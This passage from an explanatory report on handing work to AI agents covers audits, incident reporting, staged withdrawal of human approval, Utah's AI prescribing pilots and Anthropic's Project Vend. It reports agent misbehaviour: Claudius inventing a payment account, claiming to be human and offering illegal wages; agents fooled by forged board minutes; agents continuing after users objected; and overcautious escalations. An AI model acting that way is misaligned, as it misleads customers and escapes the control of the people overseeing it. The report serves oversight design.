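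A weaker model can make the estimate less precise. If it had flagged eight decisions in the sample and still missed one of the four errors, the standard error would rise to about 1.8 points, and the retailer would do better to ignore the model. Chen and colleagues describe a tuned version, PPI++, that gives the model's verdicts less weight when they are less informative. They also prove that, in large samples, prediction-powered inference is more precise than the Rogan–Gladen formula.

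The correction works only if people check a random sample of decisions. If they check only the decisions the model flagged, they will learn how often its flags are wrong but not how many errors it missed. Each new version of the agent also needs a new sample. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that a correction measured on one system can badly distort the result for another.

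### Who should do the auditing

A supplier may offer to employ the reviewers, as in Utah's prescription pilots. Its staff know the system well and can review decisions every day, but their employer could lose the contract if they find a high error rate. The retailer's staff may want to find errors if they expect the agent to replace them. Hiding who made each decision reduces both problems, but someone without a stake in the result still has to run the audit.

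At the refund desk, that could be an internal auditor who doesn't work in customer service, or an outside firm whose fee doesn't depend on the outcome. The auditor needs direct access to the logs, because a supplier that selects the records could leave out unfavorable ones. The auditor should draw the random sample, prepare the planted errors and calculate the error rate, even if the supplier's staff do the daily reviews.

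Each month, the auditor can also have an employee decide 50 requests where the supplier's reviewers passed the agent's decision, without showing the employee that decision. This would cost £233 a month. If none of the 50 shows an error, the error rate among the decisions the reviewers passed could still be as high as 6%, by the rule of three. After three months without an error, that limit would fall to 2%.

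The supplier should not see the planted errors in advance. When Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tested Anthropic's automatic check, it kept one set of attacks hidden from Anthropic, so Anthropic could not adjust the check to those attacks before Apollo tested it again.

### Reporting incidents and near misses

Audits cover only a sample of decisions, so anyone who notices a serious problem should report it at once. Ezell and colleagues use the OECD's definitions, under which an AI incident leads to harm and an AI hazard could plausibly lead to harm. A near miss is a hazard that was stopped in time. At the refund desk, near misses include a wrong £400 refund that an employee cancels during the 24-hour hold and a £600 payment that the payment system blocks.

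A report should include the time, the agent's version, the tools involved, the degree of review and the relevant part of the log. It should also include who noticed the problem, how long that took and what happened when they tried to stop it. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) classified 695 incidents and found 60 in which nobody had a chance to intervene in time. In another 42, somebody recognised the problem but could not regain control, most often because the agent continued after the user objected.

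If an error is serious, the employee stops the agent first, then immediately reports to the supervisor. The head of customer service and the auditor should receive the report the same day, even if the supplier has not yet investigated. If the agent has disclosed a customer's data, the retailer may also have to notify the data protection regulator, usually within 72 hours in Britain.

Near misses can wait for a weekly meeting, but employees should report them on the same form. They will report fewer if reports count against the reviewer who approved the decision, so the retailer should keep these reports out of staff appraisals. A rise in reports may mean only that employees have become more willing to report, so the auditor can compare it with the number of payments the system blocks, which doesn't depend on that willingness.

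## How is human approval withdrawn in stages?

Audits and incident reports show how well an agent works under its current level of review. Before people check less of its work, the agent should pass a *stage gate*, a set of written conditions for giving it more autonomy. The conditions specify the evidence required, the minimum time at the current stage and who must sign off. Separate rules determine when the agent goes back a stage.

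### Gates at the refund desk

The retailer could set three gates between the four degrees of review.

| Move | Evidence | Minimum time |
|---|---|---|
| Shadow running to approval before action | Agent and staff both decide 2,800 requests; difference in ordinary errors within the margin; all limits pass their tests | 1 month |
| Approval before action to review after action | Agent meets all three pass marks on 3,150 live requests | 9 weeks |
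| Review after action to review of a sample | No more than two serious errors in 3,150 further requests; staff reverse wrong decisions within one working day | 2 months |

Once the agent decides all routine requests, it will handle the 3,150 in the last row in just over a month. The retailer still waits two months, because customers the agent wrongly refused may take weeks to complain.

The internal auditor confirms the figures, and the head of customer service signs to approve the agent's move to the next stage. The supplier and the project manager can present evidence but cannot approve the move. If nobody signs, the agent stays at its current stage.

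As human approval is withdrawn, more errors reach customers or go uncorrected, even if the agent does not change. Suppose the agent errs on 3% of routine requests, or 90 a month, and reviewers catch 80% of the errors they see. If staff review every decision before it takes effect, 18 errors reach customers. If they review every decision afterward, all 90 errors take effect and staff later reverse 72. If they review only a tenth of the decisions afterward, they reverse about seven errors and the other 83 stand.

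The retailer also writes down when the agent must return to an earlier stage. After a serious error, the agent stops, then returns to approval before action until the auditor accepts that the retailer has found and fixed the cause. If the agent is given a new model, it returns to shadow running, on old requests where possible. In the last stage, staff check 300 random decisions a month, and if they find ordinary errors in 14 or more, they go back to reviewing every decision.

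An agent that matches the staff's 2.4% error rate will reach 14 errors by chance in fewer than 2% of months. An agent with a 5% error rate will reach 14 in about 64% of months, so the retailer would usually notice the deterioration within two months. Returning to full review costs £5,400 a month and takes 200 hours of staff time in total. If nobody at the retailer can provide those hours any more, the rule is useless. The return should also be automatic, since a manager who has already announced the savings may find reasons to delay it.

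### Doctronic's agreement with Utah

Utah has published the conditions for moving between stages in several pilots where AI agents prescribe medicines. In 2024, the state legislature created an Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy. The office can set aside a state rule for a limited trial if the agency responsible for the rule agrees. The first medical pilot to use this power tests an agent from Doctronic, a health technology company, that renews prescriptions. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out the pilot's terms. Although the title calls it a draft, the parties signed the agreement in October 2025. The agent went live in January.

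The 192 eligible drugs range from vitamin E to the blood thinner apixaban and exclude controlled substances. The agent can renew an existing prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days, but it can't start a treatment or change a dose. A patient proves their identity, photographs the pill bottle or label, and answers questions about side effects, other medicines and recent health changes. The agent also looks up the patient's latest prescription in Surescripts, an electronic prescription network. If it finds a newer one with a different dose, it passes the case to a physician.

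For the first 250 patients, a physician reviews each renewal before it goes to the pharmacy. For the next 1,000, physicians review every decision afterwards. After that, they review 5–10% of renewals each month. Press accounts differ on these stages. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, for example, describes a 10% sample in the second stage, while the agreement requires physicians to review every case.

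The agreement does not fully specify when Doctronic can move from one stage to the next. It lists what the company must measure in each stage, including how often physicians agree with the agent and how often patients or pharmacists ask for a physician, but it sets no pass mark for any of these measures and no minimum time for each stage. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the company also needs the office's approval to move from the first stage to the second. But without pass marks, neither the company nor the public can tell in advance which results would justify that approval.

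The agreement also has no rule for returning to the previous stage. If Doctronic doesn't meet its obligations, the office can demand further reports and a plan to fix the problem. If the plan is inadequate, the agreement becomes void. Either side can end it at any time. A written rule for returning to the previous stage would make it easier to act early, because a regulator might hesitate to end the pilot over a fault that a month of full review would contain.

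### The first five months

In May 2026 the state published results from the pilot's first five months. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports the main figures:

| Agent's decision | Share of cases | Physician agreed | Physician disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renew | 72% | 91% | 9% wanted more information |
| Escalate | 28% | 69% | 31% thought it overcautious |

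Fierce Healthcare describes the sample as small, but neither article gives the number of cases. If there were 250, the agent would have recommended 180 renewals and physicians would have agreed with about 164. The 95% confidence interval for the agreement rate would then run from 86% to 94%.

The state also reported a higher figure: at least one physician found the renewal appropriate in 97% of the recommended renewals. A second physician reviewed a case only when the first wanted more information, so the second review could only raise the figure. If second physicians had also reviewed the 91% that the first accepted and questioned 5% of those, both physicians would have accepted 86% of all recommendations.

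Doctronic's own physicians reviewed the recommendations, so the company had an interest in the result. But the physicians questioned one recommendation in eleven, which suggests that they were not approving everything. The state has since started an independent review.

After about three months, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy reported on its status page, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, that it knew of no serious safety incidents. The page adds that Doctronic rated the possible harm in each disagreement no higher than "minor-to-moderate risk". Outside testers who tried to mislead the agent found potential vulnerabilities, but the office judged that the safeguards made harm to ordinary users unlikely.

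The office acknowledges on the same page that it has no robust evidence of benefits yet, because it scheduled most of those measurements for later stages. Some of them have to wait, since the agent saves physicians little time while they approve every renewal. But the time physicians spend on each review is easiest to record at this stage, and it determines how much time the later stages could save.

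### What agreement with a physician measures

The 91% measures how often a physician would also renew the prescription, given the information the agent had gathered. If the agent fails to ask about a new heart medicine, the physician may not learn of it either, and both may approve a dangerous renewal. In May, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy examined in its *Policy Memorandum* (2026) whether the pilot should require access to the patient's existing health record. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides prepared for the state's medical board, lists stricter requirements for such records among the changes to the pilot.

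A high rate of agreement can also hide which mistakes the agent makes. A needless escalation delays a patient's medicine, while a wrong renewal may harm the patient. Assuming physicians would have renewed every prescription whose escalation they called overcautious, they agreed with 85% of the agent's decisions, compared with 74% if it had renewed everything. The agent's screening raised the share of acceptable renewals from 74% to 91%, but it also held back some that physicians would have approved.

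An agent can raise its agreement rate on renewals by escalating more of the doubtful cases, so a gate also needs a limit on needless escalations. Adam Oskowitz, one of Doctronic's founders, told Fierce Healthcare that the company could tune the system to approve more. The 91% figure would not apply to the tuned version. In its data sheet, as quoted by TechTarget, the state calls overcaution "appropriate and welcome" in a new system and says it will not rush to reduce it.

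Disagreement does not prove that the agent is wrong, either. In its application to the state, Doctronic cited a study of 500 urgent-care consultations that its founders co-wrote. The agent's leading diagnosis matched the clinician's in 81% of the consultations, and experts who reviewed the mismatches preferred the agent's answer in 36.1% of them. According to the state's slides, reviewers also agree with the renewal agent as often as they agree with each other. If physicians often disagree with each other, even an excellent agent could not reach 98% agreement with them.

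But even if the rates of disagreement are equal, the agent may be less safe than a physician because its errors could be more serious. For example, two physicians might disagree about whether a blood test is recent enough, while the agent overlooks a drug interaction. To compare the consequences, the state would need to know what happened to patients afterwards. It could also add a blind second review of a random sample, based on the full health record.

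### Pilots with numerical gates

Utah's later agreements set stricter conditions. In March 2026 the state signed one with Legion Health, whose agent renews psychiatric medicines, as TechRepublic's *Utah Lets an AI Chatbot Renew Some Psychiatric Prescriptions in New Pilot* reported. The agreement covers maintenance drugs for conditions such as depression and anxiety. In its briefing on the agreement, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy lists hard stops, including pregnancy, signs of mania and thoughts of suicide, that require the agent to hand the case to a clinician.

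Nolla Health's pilot, which began on 5 October, goes beyond renewing prescriptions. Its agent analyses photographs of a patient's face and issues first-time prescriptions for acne treatments. It can choose from only eight creams and gels, and hard stops exclude patients who are under 18, are pregnant or have severe acne.

| | Doctronic | Legion Health | Nolla Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval before action | First 250 patients | First 250 requests | First 100 patients, two physicians |
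| Review after action of every case | Next 1,000 patients | Next 1,000 requests | Next 400 patients, weekly |
| Review of a sample | 5–10% a month | Monthly random sample | At least 10% a month |
| Agreement needed to move on | No figure in the original agreement | Above 98%, then above 99% | At least 95% after the first stage, with no missed hard stop |

Nolla's patient numbers come from HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor's Visit In One State* (2026), and the requirement for two physicians comes from the office's FAQ. Other accounts vary slightly. In KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*, Nolla's medical adviser put the second stage at about 500 patients, and the FAQ refers to "hundreds of cases" before the first gate.

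The state approved two more pilots alongside Nolla's. August AI will renew prescriptions for adults with stable long-term conditions, according to Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026), and Expect Fitness will draft exercise plans for women with pelvic floor problems. Clinicians approve the agents' decisions at first. Both companies need the regulators' written approval to reduce that oversight, HealthDay reports, so reaching a certain number of patients is not enough.

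Nolla's and Expect Fitness's pilots of first-time treatment also have the rollback rule that Doctronic's original agreement lacks. Under the FAQ, a company must report a severe adverse event, a data breach or a critical system failure within 24 hours. The agent then immediately loses its autonomy, and clinicians go back to reviewing every case. This resembles the retailer's rule for serious errors. Because it applies only to severe events, a slow rise in ordinary mistakes would need a separate trigger, such as the retailer's limit of 14 errors in 300 checks.

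Whether a company passes such a gate can depend on the counting rules. Doctronic would miss Nolla's 95% mark with its 91% figure but meet it with its 97% figure, although both describe the same agent behavior. Neither figure would satisfy Legion's gate, which allows at most four disagreements in the first 250 requests. The gate therefore has to specify how to count second opinions and needless escalations.

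Nolla says its agent agreed with doctors in more than 96% of cases in internal tests, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Is Now Writing Prescriptions For Acne In This US State*. If the true agreement rate is 96% and the gate uses 100 cases, the agent has a 79% chance of passing. An agent with a true rate of 92% would pass 18% of the time. The gate therefore only roughly separates good agents from mediocre ones, and adding cases would improve it more than raising the pass mark.

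### What 100 or 250 patients can show

Small early stages can reveal common faults, such as an agent that often misreads labels, but they provide very little evidence about rare harm. After 250 patients without a serious error, the true rate of serious errors could still be as high as 1.2% by the rule of three, which is six times the retailer's limit for refunds.

| Cases without a serious error | 95% upper limit | Chance of seeing at least one error that occurs once in 1,000 cases |
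|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 10% |
| 250 | 1.2% | 22% |
| 500 | 0.6% | 39% |
| 1,250 | 0.24% | 71% |

The last two rows correspond to the first two stages of Nolla's and Doctronic's pilots combined. Even after both stages, an error that harms one patient in 1,000 could easily have gone unseen, and the final stage is not designed to find it. If the agent renewed 1,000 prescriptions a month and made one such error each month, a sample of 5–10% would contain one only every 10 to 20 months, on average. Complaints, pharmacists and reports of side effects are more likely to reveal such an error.

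Nolla's requirement of no missed hard stops is weaker than it sounds, for the same reason. Suppose one patient in ten has a condition that should stop the agent. The first 100 patients would include only ten such cases. An agent that recognised all ten might still miss up to 26% of such cases in the long run. The company could test this better by submitting invented patients with each of the excluded conditions.

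For Doctronic, the 250 patients are also spread over 192 drugs, an average of 1.3 patients per drug. Under the original rule, the agent could have moved to the second stage for blood thinners after handling mostly allergy tablets. The state now requires 250 filled prescriptions in each group of medicines before that group can advance. If the groups match the nine classes in the drug list, the first stage will cover at least 2,250 prescriptions.

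That is a clear improvement, but the count now refers to prescriptions, while the original agreement counted patients. Matt Pavelle, Doctronic's other founder, told Fierce Healthcare that many patients immediately renew a second medicine and sometimes a third. If each patient renewed three medicines in the same group, 250 prescriptions would come from about 83 people and provide less evidence than 250 independent cases.

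Small stages can still be reasonable. The patients already take the medicines that Doctronic renews, and the side effects of Nolla's creams are mostly redness or dryness. Physicians still review every decision in the second stage, so they can correct a repeated mistake before it affects thousands of people. Requiring 1,500 clean cases before any autonomy would also delay the benefits to patients who can't easily see a doctor. These are reasons to move one step at a time, but completing the second stage doesn't prove that serious errors are rare.

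Nolla's medical adviser, Zaid Fadul, called the first 100 patients critically important, but also a chance to repeat live what the company had already tested on more than 10,000 cases. Those earlier cases could show how well the agent classifies photographs, but not whether real patients take usable ones or mention a pregnancy. The live stage therefore has to be a test that the agent can fail.

### The dispute over the Doctronic pilot

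On 20 April the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026), which advises the state on licensing physicians, called for the pilot's immediate suspension. It had learned of the agreement only after the system was live. The board argued that a clinician must reassess the patient at every renewal, because doses, side effects and interactions change. Without this reassessment, patients could stay on outdated treatment for months or years.

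The state refused the next day in the Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026). It pointed out that a physician still approved every renewal, that medical specialists had reviewed the plan before launch, and that the office could change or cancel the pilot if it missed its safety benchmarks. It also invited the board to examine the data and future proposals.

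The physicians' approval was a good reason not to suspend the pilot in April, provided they checked carefully. That reason will no longer apply in the second stage, when renewals reach pharmacies before anyone reviews them. The board's objection will then have to be answered with evidence, and the promise to cancel the pilot for missing its benchmarks means little if the benchmarks have no numbers.

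The consumer group Public Citizen (2026) supported the board's view in May, arguing that renewal often requires individual judgement and is not a low-risk administrative task. Doctronic had argued in its application that clinicians often renew prescriptions without any contact with the patient. Both may be right, since a careful physician might do better than the agent, while the hurried renewals that patients actually get might be worse than the agent's. The agreement doesn't include a comparison group of ordinary renewals, so the pilot can't show how often physicians make the same mistakes.

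Michelle Mello, a professor of health policy and law at Stanford University, took a more mixed view of the pilot in *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026). She credited it with meaningful safeguards. One of her two main criticisms, as TechTarget summarises them, is that the contract does not make clear how far Doctronic is liable for errors that injure patients.

The agreement preserves patients' right to sue, but the licensing division promises not to enforce several professional conduct rules against a physician who is only the named prescriber and has no contact with the patient. This is hard to reconcile with the office's FAQ, which describes the licensing standards for responsible clinicians as "untouched". The FAQ lists two protections that address part of Mello's criticism. Companies must carry malpractice insurance that covers the AI or insure themselves,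 and they can't broadly disclaim liability in their terms of use.

Mello's second criticism is scope creep, in which a company significantly changes a system after its approval and nobody examines the changes as closely as the original. Doctronic's agreement anticipates continual improvement of the agent but does not require a new count of cases after a change. Pavelle also wants to add medicines that Doctronic initially left out, such as some for diabetes, and Fadul would like Nolla to treat patients from the age of 13. A good record with the current drugs and patients would not cover the new ones, so each expansion should start again at the first stage.

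Federal regulators seem unlikely to impose such a rule. Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that the Food and Drug Administration has signalled that it does not plan to intervene. Most of the pressure for changes has come from within Utah. The office now has a joint working group with the medical board, and it removed two drugs from Doctronic's list: butalbital, a headache medicine, and flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats. Nolla met the board before it was approved, and a physician chosen by the board oversees the reviews of Nolla's prescriptions, which gives them some of the independence that Doctronic's reviews lacked. KPCW's *Utah's new agreements could bring AI to more healthcare processes* (2026) reports that outside evaluators will also examine the new pilots.

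In October 2026 a physician still had to approve every renewal that Doctronic's agent recommended, according to Origo's *Már gyógyszert is felírhat a mesterséges intelligencia, de hol az orvos?* (2026). The twelve-month agreement ends that same month, and extending it requires a decision by the office. Because the pilot is still in its first stage, the office must decide without results from the reduced review that is supposed to save physicians' time.

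## What must change in the work around the agent?

If the retailer hands routine requests to the agent and changes nothing else, the pilot partly tests a process designed for people. Suppose the warehouse takes up to three days to record a returned parcel, and until then the order system shows the goods as missing. Experienced staff know to phone the warehouse before refusing a refund. Nobody wrote this step down, so the agent refuses without checking. If this happens on one routine request in 100, the agent wrongly refuses 30 customers a month. This error alone would use up the one-point margin for an agent that otherwise matched the staff.

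The retailer has to add the carrier's delivery date to the order record. A better model probably wouldn't help, because the date isn't currently in anything the agent can read.

Shadow running is a good way to find such gaps. In the earlier example, staff were right and the agent wrong on 28 of 1,000 requests. The retailer can ask the employee who decided each of those 28 what they knew that the agent didn't. Someone can also sit beside an employee for 20 requests and note every phone call and every question to a colleague.

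### Mapping the steps

The retailer can then list the steps in order and mark whether the agent, a fixed rule or a person will do each one.

| Step | What staff do now | In the pilot |
|---|---|---|
| Check eligibility | Read the order date and price | Rule |
| Confirm that the goods came back | Read the order record, phone the warehouse about recent parcels | Rule, using the carrier's delivery date |
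| Work out what the customer wants | Read the message | Agent |
| Decide a routine request | Apply the refund policy | Agent, with staff review |
| Decide a hard request | Apply the policy, ask a colleague | Person |
| Send the money | Press a button | Rule, after the 24-hour hold |
| Notice a faulty product | Mention it when the same item keeps coming back | Person, from a weekly list of returns |

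The agent takes over two of the seven steps. Staff do the last step in the course of other work, and no procedure mentions it. Without the weekly list, the agent could issue 40 refunds for the same faulty kettle model before anyone asked the supplier about it.

The map should also show when each decision becomes awkward to change. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool built by Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi, that checks clinicians' notes and warns them of likely errors. Penda first considered running the check when a patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy. By then the clinician had often explained the next steps to the patient and was reluctant to change them, so Penda moved the check to the moment a clinician finishes filling in a field.

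Organisations may find it hard to see where AI fits into their work. *Mapping AI into Production* reports a field experiment with 515 fast-growing startups, some of which received information about how other firms had reorganised production around AI. Those startups found 44% more uses for AI, completed 12% more tasks and had 1.9 times the revenue of the others. The revenue gains were largest among the most successful firms, so a typical firm should expect less, and a refund desk is also much harder to reorganise than a startup.

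### Project Vend

Anthropic changed both the agent and the work around it in an experiment with a small shop. *Project Vend* (2025) describes the first phase, in which Anthropic and Andon Labs, an AI safety evaluation firm, had a Claude model run the shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The shop was a refrigerator, some baskets and a self-checkout tablet. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set prices and dealt with customers in the office chat. It could search the web, keep notes and message Andon Labs, whose staff restocked the shelves and also played the wholesaler without telling the agent.

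Claudius lost money, most steeply when it bought metal cubes and sold them for less than it had paid. It passed up an offer of $100 for a six-pack of soft drinks that costs $15 online. For a time it told customers to pay into an account it had made up. Customers also talked it into discounts. When one pointed out that almost everybody in the shop qualified for its 25% employee discount, Claudius said it would end discount codes, then offered them again within days. At the end of March 2025 it began claiming to be a person, and the next morning it promised to deliver goods while wearing a blue blazer. Anthropic doesn't know what caused this.

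The second part of Anthropic's *Project Vend* (December 2025) reports what the two companies changed. Claudius got customer records, a web browser for comparing suppliers, and an inventory system that always showed what each item had cost. It could also collect payment before ordering. It still had no way to pay suppliers itself, so a person had to approve every purchase. Anthropic also required it to research the price and delivery time before answering a new request. It then quoted higher prices and longer delivery times, but both were more realistic.

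Weekly losses became rare. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence*, Anthropic's chart shows a profit every week from October. Some products still lost money, including hats with the shop's logo.

Anthropic also added two more agents. One designed and sold merchandise, which worked well, perhaps because its job was clearly separate. The other, named Seymour Cash, acted as chief executive and had to approve financial decisions. Discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways by half, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled, and each refund or credit gives up the entire sale. Cash approved about eight requests for lenient treatment for every one it refused. It ran on the same model as Claudius and shared many of its weaknesses. Judged by discounts alone, Cash would have looked like a success, so the retailer should count all the money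 its agent gives away.

Other failures involved breaches of the law or unverified claims. Both agents were ready to sign a contract fixing the price of onions for January until an employee told them that a 1958 US law bans such deals. Claudius offered a security guard job at $10 an hour, below California's minimum wage. After an employee claimed, without evidence, that colleagues had voted for a certain name for the chief executive, Claudius announced that a member of staff had won the job.

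Customers who set out to deceive the agents did more damage. Anthropic lent the shop to the Wall Street Journal, whose reporter Joanna Stern describes what happened in an article carried by To Vima. Nearly 70 journalists had access to the first version and persuaded it to set every price to zero, and it was soon more than $1,000 in debt. After a week Anthropic replaced it with the newer version, which resisted until a journalist produced forged board minutes, which Cash accepted, making everything free again.

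Andon Labs went from an AI-run vending machine to AI-run shops and cafés within a year, according to Lichtenberg's *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine* (2026). One shop in San Francisco opened in April 2026 with an agent called Luna in charge and $100,000 to spend. After five months, it had just over $60,000 left and had taken in about $20,000, according to etailment's *KI-Agentin Luna* (2026).

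### Separating the model from the process

Claudius improved between the two phases, but the experiment can't show why. Anthropic replaced Claude Sonnet 3.7 with Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5 while adding the tools and procedures, and it kept adjusting the set-up throughout. Anthropic counts the procedures among the most effective changes. The Decoder goes further and credits structure over the model's intelligence, which may be right but doesn't follow from the data. Employees also grew tired of asking for discounts, and the cubes became easier to sell at a profit after Andon Labs bought a laser engraver.

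The newspaper's trial also changed the model and added the chief executive at the same time. The journalists had a week's practice before they dealt with the newer version, which biases the comparison against it. The San Francisco shop will have the same problem, because its founders told KTVU they would switch to new models as they came out (*New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*).

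A better design would test all four combinations of old or new model with old or new process. By the end of the second phase, Anthropic had four vending machines in three cities. Each machine could have run every combination for two weeks, in a different order from the others, so that differences between offices and seasons would largely cancel out. Bad purchases from one period would still be on the shelf in the next, so each machine would need to start every period with the same goods and cash. Customers would also remember their tricks from earlier periods, and no schedule could completely remove that effect.

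The refund desk can do this more easily, because it can run the same old requests through each combination and have the judges mark the results. It should also include its staff. Suppose the repaired process adds the delivery date to the order record, and the ordinary error rates are as follows:

| | Old process | Repaired process |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | 2.4% | 2.1% |
| Agent, old model | 3.5% | 2.6% |
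| Agent, new model | 3.1% | 1.9% |

A retailer that changed everything at once would see only the fall from 3.5% to 1.9%. In the table, the repair alone removes 0.9 percentage points and the new model alone removes 0.4. Together they remove 1.6, more than the sum of their separate effects, perhaps because the new model makes better use of the date.

The final agent beats the staff's old rate by 0.5 points, but some of that gain comes from making the delivery date visible, which also helps people. Compared with staff who can see the date, the agent is only 0.2 points better. The retailer should therefore make such repairs before it measures the human baseline, or it will credit the agent with an improvement that the repairs alone would have brought.

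### Where the queue goes

An agent that decides a request in two minutes doesn't shorten the customer's wait if the decision then sits in a queue for approval. If the agent decides all the routine requests, the retailer could assign one of the five employees who handled requests to approve those decisions, three to handle the hard requests, and one to do other work.

| Work | Employees | Requests a day | Time each | Hours needed | Hours available |
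|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve the agent's decisions | 1 | 150 | 4 min | 10 | 8 |
| Decide hard requests | 3 | 50 | 20 min | 16.7 | 24 |

The reviewer falls behind by two hours, or 30 decisions, every day. After a week, 150 customers are waiting, and a new request takes more than a full working day to reach the front of the queue. But the four employees have 32 working hours a day between them, and their work takes fewer than 27. If the other three spent a combined two hours a day on approvals, this would remove the queue.

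The pilot wouldn't reveal this problem, because the agent gets only half of the routine requests during the nine weeks, and one reviewer can approve those 75 daily decisions in five hours. To rehearse the full load, the retailer can have the reviewer check 150 decisions recorded during shadow running, including some planted errors, in one day.

If the retailer later opened a second shop and requests rose by half, the hard ones would take 25 of the 32 hours. That would leave seven hours for 225 approvals, or less than two minutes each instead of four. Reviewers trying to clear the queue would shorten their reviews without anyone deciding that they should.

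*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) describes something similar at a software company. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. A pull request is a proposed change to the code, which a colleague normally reviews before it is merged. The study covered 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

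| | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer, per month | 21.2 | 44.3 (2.09 times) |
| All pull requests | – | 3.1 times |
| Developers who review | – | 1.5 times |
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| With a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Reviewed by an AI tool | 19% | 84% |

Each reviewer's load roughly doubled. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month and approved twice as many without a comment. If the percentages and the growth in volume share roughly the same starting point, the number of changes that no person reviewed rose about ninefold.

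Human review remained slow even after the company's overall waiting times fell. At the worst point in 2025, the slowest tenth of merged pull requests took at least 66 hours, and this figure then fell. For pull requests that a person reviewed with comments, it peaked at 114 hours and was still about 73 in 2026, compared with 63 before the rise. The overall figure improved because fewer changes went through this slower review.

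He et al. found no sudden drop in quality. The share of pull requests that undid earlier changes did not rise, and developers were no more likely to follow AI-written code with a repair than with a new feature. Automated reviewers may have caught the problems that people would have caught. But counting reversals and repairs misses faults that surface later and code that gradually becomes harder to maintain. Judging the review at a refund desk by complaints would have a similar weakness, because complaints miss most errors.

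The developers also chose when to start using AI, so we can't attribute all of the doubling to it. He and colleagues compared each developer with coworkers in the same month and estimate a gain of 1.46 times. They consider even that closer to an upper limit than an average, because the company didn't limit spending on AI tools and had many new projects.

Reviewers elsewhere also seem to have too much to review. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) counted human reviewers' comments per thousand lines of code. By June 2026, the rate had fallen to 36% of its early 2024 level for changes with traceable AI use and to 46% for other changes. Work done without AI may therefore also get less attention, although untraced AI use could explain part of the drop for other changes. In open-source projects studied in *On Autopilot?* (2026), 79% of the merged pull requests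 that people had written with AI received no review or comment from anyone else.

Organisations may then use AI to review AI output. Interviews in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) suggest that a growing number of pull requests leads developers to adopt AI review. This can be sensible, but He and colleagues recommend deciding in advance which changes may skip human review, and setting targets for how many changes people review and how thoroughly. The refund desk already has such a rule in its stage gates. Each week, it also needs to report the average review time and the share of planted errors caught, next to the number of requests closed.

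### The people around the agent

Before the pilot, each employee decides about 30 routine requests and ten hard ones a day. Once it starts, three of the four employees decide about 17 hard requests each, and the fourth spends the whole shift reading the agent's decisions. At Alibaba, staff did slightly better on the chats the agent left to them, but that agent could take fewer than a tenth of all chats. The refund agent takes three quarters of the requests, including the easy ones that gave people a rest. If the staff's error rate on hard requests rises above 8.8% during the pilot, the retailer should count the extra errors against the delegation.

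Pay may need to change as well. An employee who now closes five requests an hour will close three when they are all hard, and a bonus based on requests closed would fall by 40%. A reviewer paid by the number of approvals has a reason to approve decisions without checking them carefully. The retailer could base both bonuses on a graded sample of decisions, and raise reviewers' basic pay if it expects its most experienced people to take the job.

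Faster output can also lengthen the working day. At the company studied by He and colleagues, the share of activity outside normal hours rose from 7% to 11%, and developers were active about one more day a month. Part of this may only reflect developers making more changes, since each change leaves a timestamp.

Supervising the agent is a different skill from deciding refunds, but it depends on that skill, and people who stop deciding routine requests will lose practice. New employees have a bigger problem, because they normally learn the policy on easy requests. The monthly audit already includes 140 blind second reviews of routine requests, or 28 each if five people share them. A new employee needs many more, so the retailer could set aside one day of routine requests each week for training instead of sending them to the agent.

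A tool that comments on people's decisions may help them learn. At Penda, the share of visits in which the clinician's first entries triggered a serious warning fell from 45% to 35% during the study. Korom and colleagues suggest that clinicians were learning from the tool, though they may also have learned to write notes that don't trigger warnings. On hard requests, the refund desk could show staff the agent's answer after they have decided.

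Luna, the agent in the San Francisco shop, supervises people, which creates work for them that no process map would list. According to etailment, Luna didn't reliably follow labour law unless the employees checked that it did, and Andon Labs had to step in several times. Luna let 27 late arrivals pass without a warning. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that Luna later dismissed someone who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, but only after being reminded of the staff policy it had written and then forgotten.

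The refund staff will also wonder whether they are helping to eliminate their own jobs. The desk now needs 800 hours of work a month, or five jobs. With the agent, it would need 533 hours under full review, or about 353, just over two jobs, if staff review only a sample. Staff can work this out, and those who expect to be dismissed have a reason to keep quiet about the warehouse. The pilot depends on their help to discover unwritten habits, report near misses and review fairly.

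Telling staff before the pilot what will happen to the freed hours would help. The retailer could promise that for a year nobody will lose their job because of the pilot, and offer training for other work. Keeping that promise costs money, but the retailer needs those people anyway in case it has to return to full review. A retailer that intends to cut jobs should say so, because staff who are misled may help this time but won't believe the promise made before the next pilot.

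### Tuning first, then measuring

All these repairs conflict with the rule that the agent must stay unchanged during the test. Freezing everything on the first day gives the retailer a clean measurement, but of a process it already knows how to improve. If it keeps making improvements until the last day, the final figures will mix results from arrangements that no longer exist.

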